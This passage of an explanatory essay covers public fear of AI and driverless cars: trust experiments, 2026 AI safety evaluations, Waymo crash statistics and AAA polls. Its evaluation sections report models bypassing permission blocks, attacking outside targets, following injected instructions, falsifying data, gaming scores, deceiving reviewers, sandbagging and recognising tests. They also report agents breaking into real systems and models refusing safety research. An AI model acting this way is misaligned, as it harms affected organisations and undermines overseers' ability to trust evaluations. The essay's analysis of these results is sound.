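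Yampolskiy and Fox hoped to have this kind of proof for much more powerful machines. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. Formal verification turns the program and a desired property into logical formulas, then checks whether the property holds for every possible input. For an investment adviser, the property might be that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk. If the property can fail, the check produces an example of the failure.

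| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of knowing how it works (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Holger Müller | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed people's trust in FinBot, their mistrust of it or the amount they invested. The median investment was higher with the proof, which Tausch and colleagues highlight, but a test comparing the whole distributions of investments found no significant difference. The proof made people feel that they better understood how FinBot works, which is surprising because few of them could have followed a proof.

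The experiment had enough participants to detect a modest effect but could have missed a small one. The descriptions also included the limits of each measure, which real companies rarely disclose. People who read about the certificate were told that it didn't ensure FinBot worked correctly, and those who read about the proof were told that it didn't ensure proper standards and processes.

Other results on labels conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI increased trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of this. According to Tausch and colleagues, some research found that the seals online shops display increased trust and eased customers' concerns. Shoppers also misread these seals. Customers who saw one that covered only a shop's business and security practices expected better products. A seal for "safe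 AI" could easily be misread in the same way, since an agency might check how a company handles data and customers might conclude that the machine won't hurt them.

Users have to do more work with an explanation than with a seal. Tausch and colleagues report that explanations and training have helped people match their trust to a system's actual quality, but point out that users still have to judge that quality themselves. That's reasonable to expect of a radiologist who works with the same program every day, but a lot to expect of a pedestrian.

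Regulation is also meant to ensure that someone is held accountable for harm. In their drone experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told one group that officers in the chain of command had to minimise mistakes and would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This didn't significantly increase support for the autonomous drone compared with a group that read about the same risk but not about the officers. Perhaps participants had already assumed that officers would be held accountable, or didn't believe the assurance. In another survey, 57% of 1,037 Americans thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it than other respondents. A slight improvement in accuracy increased support much more than the promise of accountability did.

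### Warning people about a flawed system

A warning label should reduce trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and tells them what they want to hear. Participants saw either no label or one of three labels of increasing severity.

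A label that only identified the adviser as AI made no detectable difference. A warning about sycophancy and a warning about its effects slightly reduced trust in the system's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively, and trust in its performance, by 0.11. People were also slightly less inclined to return, but they felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced them.

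So a warning can make people slightly more critical of a system without protecting them from it. This is worrying if the aim is to inform users rather than restrict the product, because people who have read the warning may think they are now being careful enough.

### When precaution increases fear

Halting is the most visible precaution, and visible precautions can frighten people. When Kramer and colleagues' participants learned that others already used a computer, they took this as a sign that it worked. People might likewise take others' caution as a sign of danger.

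Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this with the radiation from mobile phones and their masts, which the public in German-speaking countries calls "electrosmog". In their first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text on the electrosmog debate. It included an international commission's view that existing limits protect the public adequately. Some participants read only this text, while others also read about one of three precautions: a recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some areas.

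Participants then rated how threatened they felt from 1 to 7, which is much closer to measuring fear than a question about trust or acceptability. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, and the kind of precaution made no significant difference. The effect was small (the test statistic implies that the precautions explained about 5% of the variation in answers), but it was the opposite of what officials hope for when they adopt such measures to calm the public.

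A second experiment, with 84 people, tested the effect of a call for residents to have a say in where masts go. The call reduced trust that the authorities were protecting public health. Feelings of threat rose slightly, but not significantly.

Later work by the same group gave weaker support for the finding that precautions raise concern. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) tested 639 people at two Swiss universities and report in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* that precautions again tended to raise concern and did not increase trust. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) compared people in several countries and found effects that varied by country, were smaller than before and were often not significant. It still found no support for the idea that telling people about precautions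 makes them less concerned. It's therefore safer to conclude that telling people about precautions doesn't reassure them about phone masts than that it reliably frightens them.

The wording of the original texts may explain part of the effect. People in Innsbruck who read about Switzerland's stricter limits learned that their neighbours had more protection than they did. Those who read about demands to move masts away from schools learned that some people wanted this protection, but not that anyone had provided it. In each text, people first read that the existing limits were adequate and then read a reason to doubt it. None of these texts tested how people feel about a precaution that already protects them.

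The same distinction would matter for AI. News that scientists want a pause, or that another country has banned a system, resembles the Innsbruck texts. People learn from it that someone thinks the danger is serious, while the system keeps operating around them. A ban that removed the system from their own streets would be different, because the phone masts stayed in place in every version of the Innsbruck texts.

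People's existing beliefs probably matter as well. A precaution against mobile-phone radiation suggests a possible danger to people who have never thought about it. Someone who already expects AI to end badly learns much less from a pause, and might be relieved that the government has noticed. A company that called its model perfectly safe and then stopped training it would send the same mixed message as the Innsbruck texts, and could expect a similar reaction.

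More fear isn't always a bad result. If the commission was right about the limits, the people in Innsbruck became more worried for no good reason. But if an AI system is more dangerous than people think, a precaution that alarms them brings their level of fear closer to the actual risk.

### Would the same measure make an unsafe system popular?

The second test of "enough" is whether the fall in fear is warranted, and a measure that reassures people about good and bad systems alike fails it. Most of these experiments can't rule out that their measures do this, since participants had no way to check what they read. The drone's accuracy figures, for example, were part of a story, and an arms manufacturer could presumably win over as many people with false figures. Accuracy figures are still the most promising measure, because outsiders can compare them with how the machine performs in use,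 at least for machines that fail often enough for the failures to be counted.

A small amount of control is more troubling, because it can raise people's confidence in a model regardless of the model's quality. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model's predictions were more likely to believe that it was better than they were, although everyone had the same model. The added confidence helped them because the model did predict better than they did. If it had been worse, being able to adjust its predictions by a few points would probably still have led more of them to rely on it.

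If the TÜV certificate had worked, it would have reassured people without an inspection, so it too could have been a false reassurance. The agency's AI laboratory existed but wasn't yet certifying AI systems, and Tausch and colleagues used its name because people would recognise it.

Participants' trust in FinBot did change with the result of their investment. At the end of the experiment, Tausch and colleagues told them that five years had passed and that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Those who had gained then trusted FinBot substantially more than those who had lost. One result is poor evidence about an adviser, because it depends partly on the market, as participants had just read. A proof that covers every possible customer is much better evidence, at least about the property it proves, but it had made no detectable difference. A bad adviser that was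 lucky in its first five years would therefore have looked more trustworthy to these participants than a proven one that started just before a crash.

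## Tests of whether ethics and safety training hold in current AI systems

The participants in these experiments mostly judged imaginary machines, so their answers can't show whether anyone should be less afraid of real ones. Tests of real AI systems can help show this, and developers publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and each company reported that its new model behaved better than earlier ones. The evidence for this is fairly good, but an improved model can still be unsafe.

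### How to test a model's conduct

The simplest kind of test starts a model at a fixed point where it has to choose what to do. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an agent has just asked to run a command, and a second AI system has refused permission. The agent can stop, look for a safer way to do the job, or try to get around the refusal. Because a language model's responses vary, testers start it from this point many times and count how often it misbehaves.

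Other tests give a model a longer task and an opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs such tests in an imaginary AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work there as research assistants and checked whether they sabotaged safety research.

In an automated audit, one AI system plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. Another AI system grades the result. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way. Audits cover far more situations than people could write by hand, but they depend on the grader to detect what went wrong.

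OpenAI also tests models by rerunning real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model redo the last turn of each conversation. Another AI system simulated the computer's responses, so the model wasn't acting on live systems.

### Results from 2026

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests. The table shows how often each model failed.

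| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI system has blocked a command | Retrying the command or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access limit stands in the way of a work task | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise is extremely hard or impossible | Attacking equipment outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
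| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| The model works in ordinary office software | An unintended result, such as a purchase nobody approved | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask for approval | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every row. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have learned those specific tests. This is some evidence that good conduct carries over to new situations, as developers hope it will when they train a model on principles.

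However, the comparison may make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI wrote the hacking test after its earlier models attacked real systems in an incident. A test based on an old model's known weakness tends to favor the next model, even if the new model has undiscovered weaknesses of its own.

The last two rows show the effect of giving a model a written policy on when it must pause and get the user's approval, for instance before some purchases. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%, but neither model obeyed it every time. Astra's rate of leaking data didn't fall.

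UK AISI found worse behavior in its own test, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning, but often went beyond them anyway.

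UK AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. Souly and colleagues had found no confirmed cases in the four earlier models either, but two of those models often refused to help with the research.

In the rerun Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. OpenAI counts misconduct as serious if a reasonable user wouldn't expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting someone's stored data without asking. Less serious flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. An OpenAI engineer therefore has some reason to worry less about Astra than about Sol, but not to stop checking its work.

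Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. But Anthropic's results do not ease fears of misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents.

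Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from its models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the risk from misalignment at "very low". The September card puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", one step higher. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents outside its audit, in which models acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The audit scores themselves were its best yet.

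### Repairing failures that researchers can measure

Researchers can also use tests to improve a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this work. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

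The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100%. For each kind of misconduct, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An agent therefore scored zero for a method that improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged.

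The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misconduct. The improvements held on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the Petri audits. But when Chen and colleagues let the agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which is a good reason to distrust any safety claim that depends on a single score.

The full method reduced flattery but didn't eliminate it, closing only 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether these gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

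The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven kinds of misconduct the researchers worked on. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. A more practical test used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

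Chen and colleagues caught their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In some, they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might evade it.

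This approach works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. People would be less afraid without knowing that the case that reassured them was flawed.

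### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real work might behave better during the test. Testers look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognized tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

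The rates for Astra are higher. When Apollo tested it for OpenAI, its chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, reached 27.7% at the first setting. Given the high rates of test awareness and only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct weren't substantial evidence about its alignment.

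OpenAI compares a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to one the model has already seen in training. However, recognizing the test doesn't seem to explain why Astra did better than Sol on the rerun Codex tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When an AI judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

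Bad behavior is also harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked outsiders only because it knew they weren't real, the attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But a model can be wrong about this. UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then went beyond their authorised task.

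All these figures depend on the chain of thought being informative, and it is becoming less so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. Anthropic has similar doubts about its own models, which it thinks may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

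Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. After UK AISI extended Petri with a simulated coding job at an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often. Developers also have to avoid training that makes a model better at spotting tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased test recognition.

### What a clean record can prove

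Even if a model never recognised a test, a finite number of good runs would leave room for rare failures. Suppose that the model has the same probability p of failing in every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on p by asking which failure rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

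(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000. For a system that acts a million times a day, with each act like one test run, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't rule out 1,000. They would need three million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

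In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a rate of 0.17%. If Apollo had run the test only 100 times on Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Testers therefore need more runs to find misconduct in models that misbehave less often.

Apollo also ran a version in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. But the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 in 20,000, or up to 150 failures a day at a million such tasks a day.

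Whether this is alarming depends on the consequences of a failure. A company could probably find and correct 150 bad labels. But someone who fears a single irreversible failure, as Scher and colleagues do, can take little comfort from 20,000 clean runs, or even three million.

The bound also assumes that the test runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose testers run 10 scenarios 300 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the scenario. They have 3,000 runs but only 10 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 26% even if none fails. OpenAI's hacking test has a similar limit, because it offered Astra only two planted targets outside the exercise. OpenAI warns that finding zero attacks in this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. It expanded its discussion of such limits six days after releasing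 the model.

The bound is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If a model recognised half of 3,000 test runs and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, just 1,500 runs would be informative, and the bound would double to one failure in 500. Real users also bring situations that no tester thought of, and some deliberately look for situations where the model fails.

Real use can also be easier than a test. OpenAI selected many of its tasks because they tempt models to misbehave, so failure rates in ordinary work are probably lower. The 3/n bound can't show how much lower. To estimate that, a developer needs records of real use or reruns like those of the Codex tasks. If the monitor caught everything and the tasks were typical, the 34 serious flags in those reruns would amount to about 630 a day at a million tasks a day. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ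 from those of outside customers.

### Who does the testing

OpenAI and Anthropic ran most of these tests on their own models. OpenAI designed the tests in the table, chose what to compare and used other OpenAI models to help judge the results. Outsiders can't rerun its employees' tasks because the records are private. Readers have to take the company's word that it didn't train Astra on the tests. UK AISI and Apollo did their own work, but the results above come from OpenAI's summary of that work.

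A reader can still check whether a company's conclusions follow from what it reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts on that earlier model were more confident than its methods justified, though it doesn't claim that the model was unsafe. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His broader complaint is a reason to want outsiders to check the figures in the Astra card, though it isn't evidence that any of them are wrong.

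Anthropic has begun to allow more outside review of its safety work. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases the case for a "low" risk on a series of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has detected is "very unlikely". That claim relies partly on the company's own alignment assessment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, so the reviewers could check its reasoning but not its data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't ask for any redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

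For a second review, in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review is better evidence than the company's word alone, but it covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research and bears only indirectly on whether Claude's training holds.

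Preparing data for outsiders can also show a developer what it has missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems without authorisation. In August, while assembling records for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

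## What happened to fear when systems were deployed and when they failed

Once a machine is in public use, people can count its accidents and check whether their fear is justified. Driverless cars provide the best evidence so far. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has carried the public without drivers since 2020. AAA, the American motoring association, has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The cars have had a good safety record, but in early 2025 about six in ten drivers were still afraid to ride in one.

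### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo's own researchers carried out the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared the cars' crash rate over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with a human crash rate taken from police records for the same places and road types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. No type of crash was significantly more frequent.

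Waymo publishes running figures based on similar methods. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles and had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that average human drivers would have had. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58.

Police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human crash rate. This adjustment favours its cars, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. A bigger limitation is that the human average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep, so a driver who is always sober and rested can't assume that a Waymo car is 82% less likely to hurt someone than she is. To make that comparison, Waymo would need to know how many miles sober drivers cover, and no good figures exist.

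Critics have asked for more independent research, according to Quartz (2026), and some now exists. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Many describe scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left.

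By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures may be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, but they would give someone living there very different impressions.

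Neither comparison is large enough to show much about deaths alone. About 39,000 people die on American roads in a year, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and Waymo puts the country's annual driving at about 3.2 trillion miles. At that rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of driving. Even if Waymo's cars had halved the risk of death, nobody could yet tell from so few deaths.

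The record also covers only Waymo. Its competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports, but without mileage data it can compare only the types of crash, not their rates.

### Fear over the same years

AAA's surveys allow a rough comparison between this record and public fear.

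| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Waymo's driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | Not open to the public |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Not open to the public |
| December 2017 | 63% | Not open to the public |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Not open to the public |
| 2019 | 71% | Not open to the public |
| 2022 | 55% | Opens in San Francisco |
| 2023 | 68% | Opens in Los Angeles |
| 2024 | 66% | A study finds 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles |
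| January 2025 | 61% | Reaches 56.7 million miles, with significantly fewer injury crashes |

The series starts with Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear then fell by 15 points within 2017. A good safety record can't have caused the drop, because the cars had hardly any record and the public couldn't yet ride in them.

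In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That spring, fear was back up to 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the ten-point rise was almost certainly real. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that AAA still found 71% the following year. The Uber death was probably a large part of the reason, but AAA pointed to several high-profile incidents, and the survey can't separate their effects.

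In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, and the car dragged her along the road. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that the share of drivers afraid of driverless cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. The accident could not have caused that rise, because AAA published the 68% figure in March, seven months earlier. The first survey after the accident found 66%, which is no real change. The accident may have kept fear from falling faster, but the surveys don't show that it made drivers more afraid.

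By January 2025, fear had fallen to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car had risen from 9% to 13%. Fear fell while Waymo was building its record, but the fall since 2023 reversed only about half of the earlier rise and left fear almost exactly where it was in December 2017.

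One explanation is that people don't know the figures. Another is that AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, and drivers may be thinking of a car they saw in the news instead of a Waymo. The survey's wording may also have distorted the trend. In 2024, a quarter of drivers said they were unsure. If the early surveys made unsure drivers choose between yes and no, some of the apparent fall after 2019 came from the change in the question.

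Making the safety record better known might not reassure everyone, though. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. A 68% lower crash rate should satisfy them if they believe it. But 61% also said they weren't comfortable in a car without a human driver, and a lower crash rate doesn't change the fact that the car has no driver.

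Drivers may object to full autonomy more than to the technology itself. In AAA's early 2017 survey, 78% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, yet 59% wanted autonomous features in their next vehicle (Fortune, 2017). Bigman and Gray similarly found that people welcome a machine as an adviser to a doctor but not as a replacement. People can also expect a technology without accepting it. In AAA's 2019 survey, only 19% were comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car, but 55% thought most cars would be able to drive themselves within ten years (Insurance Journal, 2019).

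### What a first ride changes

In February 2026, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car felt very or extremely comfortable about getting into one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). This doesn't show that riding made people more comfortable, because people who are terrified of driverless cars are unlikely to ride in one.

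Cox's survey comes closer, since 83% of riders said their opinion had improved after riding. But that result depends on riders remembering their earlier opinions correctly, and they too had chosen to ride. AAA's 2016 survey found more trust in semi-autonomous features among drivers whose cars had them, but people who distrusted such features would have been less likely to buy them.

A fair test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone the same questions before and afterwards. It would probably find some benefit, because it is unlikely that all of the 83% who reported a change of heart were mistaken. But the result would apply only to people willing to volunteer.

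First rides also can't have changed national opinion much so far, because only 5% of Pew's 5,119 respondents had taken one. Even if riding caused the entire 35-point difference between riders and non-riders, it would have raised the share of Americans who are very comfortable by less than two points.

A single ride is almost worthless as evidence of safety, even though it seems to persuade people more than 271 million miles of data. On Waymo's figures, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of involving an injury crash, compared with about 1 in 53,000 for an average human driver. But a car 100 times as dangerous as a human driver would still complete about 99.8% of such trips without an injury crash, and most of its passengers would get out feeling calmer. Waymo's crash records give its passengers good reason to be calm, but most of them have probably never read those records.

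A ride in a driverless car may reduce fear more for people whose fear wasn't about crashes. They may worry that the car will brake violently or that they won't know what to do without a driver, and a trip is good evidence about both.

Familiarity with driverless cars may reduce the fear of riding in them but leave the fear of losing work in place, or even strengthen it. In a UC San Diego survey of 4,631 Americans, about 85% expected the cars to lead to job losses (KPBS, *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*, 2026). About 46% expected a wider gap between rich and poor, and 6% a narrower one. People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them, but were also more likely to expect them to increase inequality and disrupt jobs.

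### AI agents that broke into real systems

AI agents don't have a record comparable to Waymo's, and in 2026 several entered systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring program worked.

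At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it later found a fourth case. Another agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

These incidents only partly fit Bryson and Kime's view that the danger of AI lies in the people who control it. Human carelessness was involved, since Anthropic's tests shouldn't have been able to reach real organisations. But nobody at OpenAI ordered 700 agents to attack Hugging Face. By August, people had better grounds than in June to fear that agents would exceed their instructions and that their developers might not notice at once.

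Whether more people felt afraid after these incidents is unknown, because no pollster seems to have published answers to the same question from just before and just after any of them.

Comparing different polls can't fill the gap. In January 2025, AAA found that 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a driverless car. In February 2026, Pew found that 71% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in one. In April 2026, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, published a poll in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. The 20-point difference between the first and last polls doesn't show that fear rose over those 15 months, because being concerned is milder than being afraid, sharing a road is different from taking a ride, and drivers are not the same population as adults.

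Surveys differ widely even on how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. In early 2026, Pew found that 5% had, while Batur and Pendyala, of Arizona State University, report about 7% from a survey of 8,567 adults at almost the same time. Later in the year, Cox put the figure at 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Ridership grew in 2026, but it's unlikely to have more than tripled in a few months, so the surveys probably reached different kinds of people or described the cars differently. When surveys differ this much on a factual question, a change of a few points in worry about AI between two polls is very weak evidence that worry has changed.

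Repeating the same question would help a lot, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of one incident. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic came within weeks of each other. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and both companies released stronger models in September. A rise in fear between June and October could have come from any of these events. A pollster who had asked the question every day could look for a jump on the day of each disclosure, though people who don't follow the news closely might take weeks to react.

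Fear rose by about ten points after the Uber death and was still high a year later, which gives some idea of what to expect from the agent incidents. However, a death on a street is easier to picture than a break-in at a company most people have never heard of, so these incidents may have frightened experts while most other people barely noticed them.

### Does a good record in one system carry over to another?

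Uber's crash apparently made people more afraid of self-driving cars in general, including other companies' cars. People may be slower to generalise from success, and that caution would be justified, because Teoh and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied. Waymo's own figures come from cities without much snow and leave out freeways, so they are weak evidence of how even Waymo's cars would perform on a snowy freeway.

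Safety figures for self-driving cars are no evidence about an AI agent with access to someone's email. Cars also mostly fail one at a time, so a fleet that drives millions of miles a month has enough separate crashes for a statistician to measure its risk and notice a bad week before it becomes a disaster. By contrast, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. When many copies of one model can fail together, a long period without incidents is much weaker evidence of how bad the next failure will be.

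### Whether disclosing failures helps

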